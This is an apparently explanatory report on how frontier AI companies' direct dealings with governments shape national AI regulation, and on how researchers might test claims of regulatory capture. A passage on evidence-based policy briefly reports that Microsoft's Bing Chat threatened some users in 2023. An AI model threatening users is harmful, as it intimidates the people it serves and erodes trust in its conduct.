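# Direct diplomacy by AI companies and its effect on national AI regulation

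## What company diplomacy is and where it meets the making of rules

Company diplomacy is direct dealing between a company and a government, at home or abroad, through meetings, written proposals, signed agreements or public pacts. A well-known early case in artificial intelligence is the 2023 tour by Sam Altman, chief executive of the ChatGPT maker OpenAI. Over four weeks in May and June, Altman and a small team visited 25 cities in 22 countries and met dozens of senior policymakers and heads of state, according to *Insights from global conversations* (2023), OpenAI's own account of the trip. In Europe, Altman met Rishi Sunak, Emmanuel Macron, Pedro Sánchez and Olaf Scholz. In June, he met Narendra Modi of India and Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea, Quartz reported.

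Altman arrived as an advocate of regulation, having asked the US Congress on 16 May for an agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most powerful AI systems. The European Union was then finishing its AI Act, which bans some AI systems and puts its strictest requirements on others it classes as "high-risk". On 24 May, in London, Altman told reporters that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act and would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Perrigo (2023) explained in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* that his complaint was narrow. The draft might put large models such as GPT-4 in the high-risk class, but OpenAI held that a general-purpose system is not high-risk in itself, and had told EU officials so in a 2022 white paper. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, replied on social media that there was "no point in attempting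 blackmail". By 26 May Altman was writing that OpenAI had "no plans to leave".

DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) includes a less noticed remark that Altman made to Reuters that week. He said the current draft would be overregulating, "but we have heard it's going to get pulled back", so he had some idea, right or wrong, of where the negotiators were heading. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was also crossing Europe that week, and according to a wire story carried by Courthouse News, he met Scholz, Breton and the two members of the European Parliament who led its work on the Act. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, published a blueprint for governing AI. Because three companies were pressing on the same text at once, nobody could credit a later change to Altman's threat alone. The episode is good evidence of access and of a public refusal, but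 only the successive drafts can show whether it changed the Act's wording.

### Who speaks for the companies

The companies are the frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and France's Mistral. Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, often appears alongside them.

Chief executives have the easiest access to heads of government, and their access has grown since 2023. In June 2026 France invited several of them to the G7 summit of large democracies at Évian. Macron sat next to Dario Amodei of Anthropic at a working lunch, and Donald Trump sat between Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Altman also met one-to-one with many of the leaders, according to Axios' *New global order* (2026).

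Most of the work falls to the companies' global affairs offices. In 2026 Anthropic created the post of chief global affairs officer and gave it to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who had just left the presidency of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute. His job covers relations with the US government and with the growing number of countries where Anthropic operates, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. OpenAI's equivalent office, under Chris Lehane, assigns staff to territories much as a foreign ministry does. One executive in Singapore handled government relations in Australia, Japan, Korea, India and South-east Asia, but was reported to be leaving after six months in The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s Singapore-based APAC policy head leaving job after 6 months, source says* (2026). In the United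 States, the company has been hiring for individual regions. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reports the hiring of a former Obama administration official for the Northeast and, for the Southeast, a Republican who had worked for the speaker of Georgia's House.

AI companies also hire outside lobbyists, who are valuable largely because of where they used to work. OpenAI is a client of the law firm DLA Piper. The head of the firm's AI practice was founding director of the Senate's AI caucus, and his colleagues include Richard Burr, a former chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*.

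Companies also act jointly. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic set up the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and others signed a letter urging senators to support the new US AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing AI. Techzine's *OpenAI is shaping AI policy, and that concerns Europe too* noted that Google's name was missing. Joint action makes influence harder to trace. The consumer group Public Citizen points out in *Generative Influence* that companies and trade associations often hire the same lobbyists, so a request may come from several of them.

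### How it differs from lobbying and from diplomacy between states

Lobbying is contact with officials or legislators meant to change a law or policy, and some countries require companies to disclose it. Much company diplomacy is also lobbying, as when Altman discussed the high-risk label with EU regulators. But a company can also offer a government a data centre, sign a cooperation agreement with a ministry or promise to let officials test a model, without mentioning any bill. Those dealings may never appear in a lobbying register, but they may still affect how a government thinks about regulating the company.

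Writers on business use the related term "corporate diplomacy" in other senses. Bolewski (2018), in *Corporate diplomacy as global management*, uses it to mean the diplomatic activity by which transnational corporations practise and influence foreign policy. The lobbyists' association AALEP, in *DIFFERENCE BETWEEN LOBBYING AND CORPORATE DIPLOMACY EXPLAINED* (2016), extends it to a company's whole external environment. Company diplomacy, as this report defines it, covers only dealings with governments, including the government of the company's home country.

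An AI lab is also not a state, though Axios called the companies at Évian "the equivalent of nation-states". Ambassadors act for a government, have legal immunity and can negotiate treaties, which bind states under international law. A company can sign a contract, or a memorandum of understanding that usually creates no legal duties, and it has to obey the law wherever it does business. Altman said at the lunch that OpenAI would "be governed by the laws of the United States". In June 2026, for example, the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models. It lifted them about three weeks later, after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments.

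### The life of a rule

A rule takes years to make, and a company can intervene at every stage, but the people it deals with and the requests it makes differ by stage.

Before anyone drafts a rule, presidents, ministers and the chairs of legislative committees set the agenda by deciding which problems deserve a rule and what sort to consider. At this stage a company can propose a new agency, steer attention towards one risk and away from another, or argue against making any rule. Altman's plea for licensing in 2023 was one such request. In the summer of 2026 Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a plan for regulating frontier AI within five weeks of one another. Constantin (2026) wrote in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three wanted independent outsiders to test the most powerful models before release, and a single US-led body to set standards. They disagreed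 about how much power a regulator should have, and Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, modelled on the one that regulates aviation. Influence at this stage is the hardest to prove, because a minister who later proposes independent testing could have got the idea from many people.

The next stage is a first draft, which in the EU almost always comes from the staff of the European Commission, since only the Commission has the general right to propose laws. In the United States, the draft may come from a legislator's aides, an agency or, for an executive order, the White House. At this stage a company usually wants a particular definition or threshold, since these decide whom the rule covers. Drafters need this wording and often lack it, so a firm that supplies good wording early may never have to argue for it later. Independent experts supply wording too. Before he held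 any post at Anthropic, Cuéllar co-led a 2025 study that helped inform SB 53, the California AI safety law that Anthropic endorsed. A law can therefore resemble a company's wishes because both drew on the same experts.

Consultation comes next, or sometimes first. The Commission invites written comments on its plans. US federal agencies must normally publish a proposed regulation, accept comments from anyone and respond to the significant ones. Companies can ask for almost anything at this stage, and researchers use consultation papers heavily because they put those requests on the record. Bills in Congress and state legislatures have no equivalent procedure, only hearings and whatever else their sponsors arrange.

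Records become sparse again at the negotiation stage. In Brussels, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each settle a position and then negotiate a common text with the Commission present. A company can approach all three. In one week in May 2023, Pichai met commissioners, a head of government and the Parliament's lead negotiators. At this stage companies ask for changes to particular clauses, such as removing general-purpose models from the high-risk class. In a US state, they would approach the bill's sponsors, committee members and the governor's staff.

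When a bill is up for adoption, the choice narrows to yes or no. Companies urge legislators to vote for or against it and ask a governor or president to sign or veto it. A public endorsement, like Anthropic's of SB 53, can matter because undecided politicians can cite it to defend supporting the bill.

After a law is adopted, officials, standards bodies and sometimes the companies themselves write the guidance that fills in its details, and companies turn their attention to what will count as compliance. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 also left important details open. It set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the US government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) observed in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the order did not say what officials were to evaluate in those 30 days.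 The order also did not make clear whether the framework would connect to the testing agreements that five AI companies already had with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing office. Whoever answers those questions will decide much of what the order means in practice.

The last two stages are the start date and later amendment. Most laws give companies time to prepare, and a company can ask for more time, or ask legislators to amend the law once it is in force. The two requests often coincide, because changing a start date set by statute generally requires amending the statute.

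### Content and timing

Some of these requests would change a rule's content, meaning its scope, duties or penalties. SB 53, for example, applies its reporting requirements to developers with high revenue, has them report on safety standards and incidents, and sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. Readers can compare these terms with earlier versions of the bill to see whether they changed.

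Other requests concern timing. A company may ask a government to allow more time to prepare, postpone a law, or never introduce it. In 2026 the EU completed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that deferred the AI Act's high-risk obligations by 16 months, while the Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August. Even if a deferral leaves every duty unchanged, it can be very valuable to a company whose products will have changed completely by the new date. It can also lead to changes in the duties themselves, because it gives opponents more time to seek them.

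Company influence is hard to study when it may have kept a bill from being written. There are no drafts to compare, and the bill's absence may have nothing to do with industry. Congress has struggled to pass technology laws of any kind, so the lack of a federal AI statute is weak evidence that a company prevented one.

Companies also have views on who should make the rules, a choice that affects both content and timing. Lehane favours what he calls "reverse federalism", in which large states pass similar laws that add up to a national standard. Meanwhile, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, OpenAI's president has helped fund a political action committee that campaigns for preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. Curi wrote that OpenAI had "successfully influenced" the AI transparency laws of California and New York, though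 she did not identify a provision that it changed.

### Why governments listen

Officials need technical knowledge that the labs have. ChatGPT caught the EU off guard after years of drafting the AI Act, and officials rushed to add provisions on systems that generate text and images. But the labs, which know the most about these systems, also have a stake in how they are regulated. When Altman said in London that there were "technical limits to what's possible" in meeting the high-risk requirements, few people in Brussels could check his claim.

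Governments also deal with AI companies to get access to their models. Where no law compels a lab to hand over an unreleased model, government testers need the lab's agreement. Foreign governments worry about supply as well. At Évian, Altman heard repeatedly that countries wanted the AI companies as dependable partners.

Governments that want AI investment in their own countries also have a reason to meet with the companies. The US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI in the United States passed $109 billion in 2024, according to CFR's *The AI Balance of Power*. OpenAI now has a programme for partnerships with governments, OpenAI for Countries. Data centres also meet opposition, mostly over electricity, and a company that needs permits and power lines is asking governments for favours as much as offering them.

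Rivalry between countries is the most widely used argument. In September 2026, Trump dined with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, who was then among those urging slower AI development. Kitson (2026) reported in *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development* that Trump confirmed the dinner but still opposed any slowdown, arguing that strict rules could let China overtake the United States. Companies can also cite this rivalry to request more government action, as Anthropic does when it lobbies for export controls on advanced chips.

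Governments can hear a company out without committing to anything, and they want things from the labs in return. According to OpenAI, the leaders Altman met in 2023 asked for safety commitments. The Pentagon has asked for more, and in March 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic sued, and the case was still in court in August.

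## Theories of company influence and the standard of proof

Economists and political scientists debated business influence long before AI, and their theories imply different ways of looking for it. If companies buy rules with votes and campaign money, a researcher should ask who profits from a rule. If governments soften rules unprompted because they want investment, there may be no letter or meeting to find.

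### Regulation as something an industry buys

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler, a University of Chicago economist, argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. For example, a quota on oil imports cost Americans $5 billion a year, but it cost each of them so little that few bothered to learn about it. The oil companies followed it closely and gave the politicians who supported it the two things a party needs, votes and resources. Stigler argued that refiners preferred the quota to $2.5 billion in cash, which would otherwise have suited them equally well, because they would have had to share the cash with every newcomer. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over the entry of new rivals.

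Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Limits were stricter where rail hauls were short and looser where farmers owned many trucks. They were also looser where roads were good, as one would expect if states only wanted to protect their roads. Together, the three factors accounted for about half the variation between states in limits for four-wheeled trucks and a quarter for six-wheeled trucks. Stigler acknowledged that his results on occupational licensing were weaker. A reassessment in ProMarket fifty years later puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

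The theory implies that established AI labs will favour licences and expensive mandatory tests, because newcomers may not be able to afford them. Altman's 2023 request for a licensing agency fits this prediction, but costly rules favour large firms whether or not anyone intends them to. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder version of the theory by the economist Sam Peltzman, who cites American drug approval and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010. Such rules may do good on balance, but large firms bear their costs more easily, and many smaller banks left the market after Dodd-Frank.

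California's SB 53 fits Stigler's theory less well, since its revenue threshold spares newcomers. But Stigler also observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. The smallest American refiners, for example, got import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, against 3.8% for the largest. His theory could therefore explain the revenue threshold too, and a theory that can explain both a barrier to small firms and an exemption for them is hard to test on a single law.

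What Stigler described is usually called regulatory capture, where regulation serves the regulated industry at the public's expense because of the industry's own efforts. Stigler never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. But companies do not always want more regulation. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use "corrosive capture" for cases in which firms get rules weakened or get officials to stop enforcing them. One of their examples is preemption in the 1990s and early 2000s, when two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. On this account, AI companies would seek exemptions, later start dates and federal laws that displace stricter state ones. In a chapter of the volume, Cuéllar, now at Anthropic, observed that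 businesses often fight regulation rather than try to build it.

### Lobbying as help for allies

Stigler's theory doesn't easily explain why lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them, which would be a waste if lobbying were a way of buying or changing votes. The price of a vote also looks too low. One careful study of farm groups' campaign contributions implied that a vote on the 1985 farm bill cost $180.

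Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, proposed that lobbyists help legislators, who care about many issues and have too little time and staff for all of them. A lobbyist who knows one issue well can offer analysis, political intelligence (who is wavering, and why) and labour. This information is costly to produce, so providing it amounts to a subsidy. In this theory, the legislator's opinions stay the same, but working on the lobbyist's issue takes less of their own time and staff.

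If a lobbyist writes a speech that the legislator had already decided to give, the subsidy saves the office some hours, which it can spend on anything. Hall and Deardorff think that most lobbying works more like a matching grant. For example, the lobbyist brings an idea for an amendment, and the legislator tells an aide to drop other work and develop it with the lobbyist. If the lobbyist adds an hour for every hour the office puts in, an hour on this issue yields two hours' work, while an hour on anything else still yields one. The office does more on the lobbyist's issue and less on something further down its list.

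Hall and Deardorff predict that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, especially productive ones such as committee chairs, and will mostly ignore opponents. They expect lobbyists to try persuasion only when a legislator has weak views, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. A study that looks for an effect on votes will therefore underestimate lobbying's influence, because much of that influence is on how hard allies work and what they draft.

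For AI rules, the theory suggests looking at who supplied the wording to a bill's sponsor. Hall and Deardorff were writing about Congress, and their theory fits European Commission officials less well because they cannot pick subjects as freely as senators, though they are just as likely to be short of technical staff. The theory also explains why safety groups with no campaign money get meetings, since they have research to offer. Hall and Deardorff had reservations, because groups that can afford more analysts and lobbyists get more of the legislature's effort, even if no legislator has done anything improper.

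### Investment and bargaining

Governments can also defer to companies that have asked for nothing. Jobs and growth depend heavily on private investment, so policymakers always have a reason to keep investors happy, as Kalaitzake (2022) explains in *Structural Power without Structure*. Political scientists call this influence structural power. Charles Lindblom wrote in 1977 of the "privileged position of business", a phrase that Blokland, in *Politics is no Match for Business*, applies to Elon Musk's dealings with the German state of Brandenburg, where Tesla built a factory. Structural power can also work through inaction. In the European bank bailouts that Woll (2016) studied, the banks forced governments to act because they could remain inactive themselves.

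If the theory holds for AI, rules should be mildest where governments most want data centres or a national AI company, and they should be mild even before anyone has lobbied over a draft. A company's leverage should also be greatest before it builds, since it cannot easily move a finished data centre.

Businesses often lose political fights, and Culpepper (2015), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, notes that earlier scholars struggled to reconcile those defeats with the state's supposed dependence on capital. According to Duck of Minerva's *The Structural Power of Business* (2016), Lindblom himself thought that business had to negotiate with government rather than simply rule, because governments controlled policy and had a legitimacy that companies lacked, among other things business needed. It is also hard to tell whether a minister who favors light rules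 is deferring to companies or sincerely believes that such rules are good for the country, and the minister may be right.

The last of these theories comes from international relations and centres on negotiation. In *Rival States, Rival Firms*, Strange, Stopford and Henley (1991) drew on Brazil, Malaysia and Kenya to argue that diplomacy had become "triangular". States still dealt with states, but they also bargained with firms, and firms bargained with each other. In the book's opening chapter, *The New Diplomacy*, Stopford and Strange argued that this happened because states had come to compete less for territory than for the means to create wealth within the territory they had, and firms controlled many of those means. In *Revisiting Rival States*, Stopford (2005) described governments that had once been suspicious of multinationals and were now offering them generous incentives.

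This theory is the closest to company diplomacy. It suggests that a clause in an AI law may be one item in a larger exchange that also covers data centres, access to models or export permission, and that researchers who read only the law will miss the rest. It also allows for the government to win, as it did when Anthropic made concessions to free its models from export controls. But the original evidence comes from three developing countries bargaining with foreign manufacturers in the 1980s, so it is an uncertain guide to how Washington deals with American labs.

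### The case for engagement, and the problem of the evidence

Officials have good reasons to talk to the companies they regulate. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter summarise a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty in which even a regulator who cares only about the public needs specialised information from firms when an industry is complex, and firms can use that reliance to their advantage. The resulting rules may favour industry and still serve the public better than a ban or no regulation. The model clearly could apply to AI, since often only the developer knows how its unreleased system behaved in internal tests. Moss and Carpenter add that complexity need not leave regulators helpless, and cite American drug regulation as a case where the information that regulation produces outweighs the problem.

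Some companies also ask for stricter rules, as Hassabis, Altman and Amodei did in their 2026 plans. Stigler's followers would suspect an attempt to burden rivals, and one check is to ask which companies the rule would bind. A rule that binds the company asking for it and exempts smaller ones would do little to hurt them. A company may also want a weak rule to head off a strong one. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president against seeking repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the "popular clamor" for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only what Olney expected.

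A more basic objection to engagement is that companies shape the facts that officials rely on. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that companies choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant threatened some users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Industry also produces and pays for much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence before regulating AI with the arguments that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used to delay action.

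Casper and colleagues' sharpest example is a 2024 article that argued for "evidence-based" AI policy. Five of its seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies, including Meta, that the article did not disclose. A later note said some authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them. The missing disclosures are a fair criticism of the article, but they do not show that its argument was wrong or that any company had asked for it. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence as part of one camp.

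The main disagreement is over what to do when there is little evidence. The 2024 article argues that governments should have strong evidence of risk before they commit to far-reaching policies. Casper and colleagues reply that waiting can make the evidence harder to get, and that the first rules should make it easier to find and study risks. Such rules would also weaken the argument for relying on the companies, because officials who can demand information depend less on the companies' goodwill.

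### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss wrote their test because they thought that people found capture too easily. A researcher who alleges it should do three things:

- state what the public interest is, in a form that others could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
- show that the industry intended this and acted on it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

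Showing that a company benefited from a regulatory decision, or had a motive to influence it, does not prove that the company did influence it. If a son quarrelled with his father days before the father's murder, they write, the police should take an interest in the son, but no court should convict him on the quarrel alone.

Stigler inferred the purpose of a regulation from its effects. The economist Roger Noll warned that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Moss and Carpenter give a case from 1927, when the US radio regulator refused to widen the broadcast band. Later writers took this as a favour to established stations, which did gain from it. But listeners and manufacturers had also supported the decision, and the historical study in Moss and Carpenter's volume found essentially no evidence of capture.

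Agreement between an AI law and a lab's wishes therefore does not meet the standard of proof on its own. It does not show that the law is bad for the public, that its text ever changed, or, if it did, who changed it.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture, using a rule's benefits (B), its costs (K) and the loss that capture causes (C). Capture is weak as long as B − K − C stays above the minimum that makes a rule worth having, and strong once it falls below. For example, if a safety law would bring benefits of 100 at a cost of 40, and lobbying causes a loss of 30, the public still gains 30 and would be worse off if the law were repealed.

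Carpenter and Moss accept that the test will miss some real capture. It excludes structural power almost by definition, because when a government softens a rule unprompted, there is no industry action to find. A researcher can therefore fail to prove capture even where companies had a great deal of influence. Companies can also influence a law without capture, for example by persuading officials to fix a badly drafted clause.

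### Counting requests

A more modest measure is preference attainment, the share of a company's stated requests that appear in the final policy. It is popular because researchers can calculate it from public comments and the finished text, but it measures only agreement between the two and cannot show whether the company influenced the policy.

Suppose a company sends a government ten requests about a draft AI law, and seven appear in the version that passes. Its preference attainment is 70%. Suppose also that two of the seven were in the draft before the company wrote, and that several governments had asked for three others. Those five might well have become law without the company. A researcher cannot simply exclude them, though, because the company may still have helped, for instance by defending a clause that others wanted to delete. The other two have no known source except the company.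 The evidence therefore supports between two and seven successes, or 20% to 70%, and even the lower figure depends on how hard the researcher looked for other sources.

A consumer group that had asked only for the five popular clauses would score 100%, perhaps without influencing anyone. A company can raise its score by requesting what it already expects to get, or lower it by opening with demands it means to drop. A company that lost on all ten points may still have stopped something it feared more. The measure also leaves out anything the company asked for in private, and it gives a corrected definition the same weight as an exemption for a whole class of models.

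### Four questions to ask of every case

1. Was the request on record beforehand? A dated letter or consultation response shows that the company did not simply welcome a decision after officials had made it. Private requests leave no such trace, and structural power may involve no request at all, so a missing record leaves the matter open.

2. Did the text move towards the request? Answering this takes the draft from before the request and the one after it. For a request about timing, the things to compare are the start dates. If the wording was there all along, the most the company can have done is protect it.

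3. Was there contact in between? Meeting registers, correspondence and interviews can show that the company reached the people who held the pen. Contact gives a company an opportunity, and the order of events matters a great deal here, because a change that officials drafted before the meeting cannot have come from it.

4. Can the researcher rule out other causes? Governments, rival companies, campaigners or the officials' own experts may have wanted the same change. The main method for a single case is process tracing, which means reconstructing a decision step by step from dated drafts, letters and meetings to test what caused it. Statistical studies and field experiments on lobbying can separate causes more cleanly, but they need many similar decisions or a chance to randomise who gets a meeting, and a national AI law offers neither. A researcher can still look for a country where the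 same companies made the same request and the rule came out differently.

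## Interviews with insiders and studies of news reports

Much of the communication between AI companies and officials is private, so some researchers have interviewed people who work close to it, and others have searched news reports for signs of it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) chose interviews for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* because most information about industry influence is not public and the influence is hard to measure.

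### Seventeen interviews

The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. One was with a congressional staffer and one with a former staffer. Five were with academics or researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with people at think tanks in the EU and Britain. One interview was with a group, so slightly more than 17 people took part, all anonymously. The researchers found them through lists of AI policy experts, web searches and referrals. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

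Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Kevin Wei first asked what AI regulation should achieve and what companies wanted from it. He then showed the interviewees a table of ways an industry can influence policy, and asked which mattered most in AI and whether any were missing. Two other team members coded the transcripts independently and rarely disagreed.

The interviewees named 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. This range of goals makes capture harder to prove, because Carpenter and Moss's test starts from a stated public interest.

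Most interviewees feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Their examples included an exemption for particular companies, and duties that fall on the businesses using a model but not on its developer. Only three discussed whether companies would use AI rules against competitors, as Stigler's theory would predict. One doubted it because the labs had yet to turn their products into successful businesses, a reason that no longer holds. Another thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model can cost a billion dollars. The former congressional staffer described something close to Stigler's idea, that a large company might want its existing practices written into law so that its rivals had to match them.

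Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence companies had. Wei and colleagues also warn against describing the policy as captured.

The interviews are also out of date because they took place before the industry-backed campaign for preemption. Wei and colleagues list preemption by a weak federal law as one possible result of capture, but none of their interviewees thought companies were then seeking that kind of change in who regulates.

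### The channels of influence

Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Examples included Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules the company wrote for itself, and the voluntary commitments AI companies made to the White House that year. A think-tank executive thought such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation, because officials start from what companies already do. Wei and colleagues add that this is not always harmful. The former staffer described a different tactic, in which companies steer a debate into technical detail. The staffer compared it to arguing with the military about its own statistics, since the other side knows more and can always produce another number.

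Thirteen interviews covered advocacy, which is direct contact with policymakers through lobbying, private meetings, dinners and panels. One interviewee had been to dinners that stretched the limits on gifts "to their broadest definition". Another said that elected officials more or less have to meet lobbyists, because refusing looks like a snub. Wei and colleagues observe that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If so, a researcher who reads only public statements will misjudge some companies' positions.

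Academic capture came up in ten interviews. This is companies' influence over scholars, who may then influence policymakers. University researchers often lack the computing power to study large models and so depend on companies for it. One AI ethics researcher recalled asking a small group at an academic conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and finding that a large share had.

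Nine interviews covered information management, in which a company chooses what officials learn. The example given was GPT-4. OpenAI published less about it than about earlier models, at a time when developers normally released such information.

Status and media capture each came up in seven interviews. Influence through status, a form of what Wei and colleagues call cultural capture, occurs when officials agree more readily with people they look up to. An employee of an EU think tank thought some politicians echoed executives' views because they wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Media capture is influence over journalists or news outlets. Interviewees mentioned sponsored articles and conferences that companies run jointly with news organisations, but both congressional interviewees said the press can be very hostile to tech companies.

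Interviewees disagreed about the revolving door, the movement of staff between government and industry. One recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. Others did not think it was a major issue yet. Four interviewees considered donations and gifts important. Only one mentioned companies deliberately slowing down the bodies that write technical standards.

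These counts record how many interviews treated a channel as important, not how much the channel changed policy. Agenda-setting may have scored highest because it matters most, or because people in think tanks follow policy debates closely and see little of the negotiations. The interviewees also chose from a prepared list.

### One hundred news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for the same kind of influence in journalism. A group of seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news stories about AI regulation. From those discussions and from earlier research, including work on other industries, the team drew up a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories:

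- direct influence on policy (four mechanisms): lobbying, private meetings, political contributions, and economic threats against a government
- conflicting involvement (three): the revolving door, companies helping to write rules without a mandate, and officials owning stakes in companies they oversee
- market influence (four), such as setting technical standards in industry consortia or recruiting small firms to oppose a policy
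- elusion of law (six), such as ignoring existing laws, stretching their meaning or retaliating against whistleblowers
- epistemic and discourse influence (ten), such as funding research, hyping a technology or playing down its risks

The team then applied the list to 100 articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection the experts had compiled, deliberately choosing stories about regulation and capture. The other 75 came from a Google News search on AI policy in the United States, the EU and Britain, covering three periods around the last negotiations on the EU AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The search returned 24,629 results. The researchers kept only stories by Reuters, which had the best reliability rating in a study of news sites. They filtered these by words in the headline, checked the titles by hand and sampled 75 of the remaining 181.

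Two researchers read each article separately and marked the mechanisms they saw. Their choices matched exactly for 21 articles, partly overlapped for 44 and had nothing in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion and dropped any label that one of them still thought was poorly supported.

The researchers counted 249 instances in total, and all but 11 of the articles contained at least one. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and elusion of law, the latter involving antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour laws. Among the arguments that accompanied these tactics, the idea that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15. *Innovation or irrelevance* (2026), by the Dutch research group SOMO, is a study of the innovation argument as large technology companies have put it to the EU.

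Lobbying appeared in ten of the 25 articles that the experts had collected, but in about two of the 75 from Reuters. The experts chose their articles because they were about capture, and a news agency mostly reports what people say and do in public, so neither figure measures how common lobbying is. The headline filter probably affected the results too. It let in stories whose titles contained "antitrust" or the name of a large company, which may partly explain why breaches of law ranked so high.

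The categories are also broad. They include ignoring copyright law, which may do real harm without changing any rule about AI. One mechanism, "playing victim", covers industry representatives who complain that rules are unfair, even though some rules are unfair. Another covers governments that adopt the industry's way of framing an issue, though a minister may do so out of conviction. Birhane and colleagues count tactics whether or not any policy followed, and they say they did not measure how much capture occurs or how the tactics affected regulation. They nevertheless want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, a strong recommendation to base on 100 news stories.

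The study attracted attention for comparing AI companies with the tobacco, pharmaceutical and oil industries, which use similar techniques, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The comparison has some support. Earlier research, which Birhane and colleagues review, found that tobacco companies manipulated information, made threats and offered weaker policies in place of strong ones. Drug companies hired former officials and funded think tanks and patient groups, while oil companies sponsored universities. But nobody coded news stories about cigarettes or oil in the same way, so the comparison is not quantitative. The researchers had also built their list of techniques partly from studies of those industries, which made some resemblance certain. And most regulated industries lobby and hire former officials, including those whose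 rules work well.

### Later interviews and surveys

Campaign groups have also interviewed insiders. For *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, spoke to about a dozen insiders and experts working on the AI Act and obtained documents from EU institutions. In 2025 it and the German group LobbyControl used interviews and lobbying papers to argue that technology companies had enjoyed "structural advantages" in the drafting of the EU's code of practice, as Kroet (2025) reported. Both groups set out to expose lobbying, so the documents, which others can check, are stronger evidence than the anonymous remarks.

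*Regulating Reality* (2025) drew on interviews with ten policymakers, six from North America and four from Europe, but asked about governing AI-generated media rather than diplomacy by companies. The researcher found the policymakers by asking participants to suggest others. The interviews also included participants from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies together with outside groups, and seven of those worked in industry. The interviewer worked in AI and thought this made people more open, which suggests that company staff, whom Wei and colleagues left out, can be persuaded to talk.

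According to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, 57% of congressional aides who responded to a CNCT Capitol Pulse poll wanted a mix of federal and state AI rules, with almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) puts the number of aides on Capitol Hill at 12,000. The result suggests that companies seeking a single federal law to preempt state rules have not persuaded most of these aides, but it does not show who or what shaped the aides' opinions.

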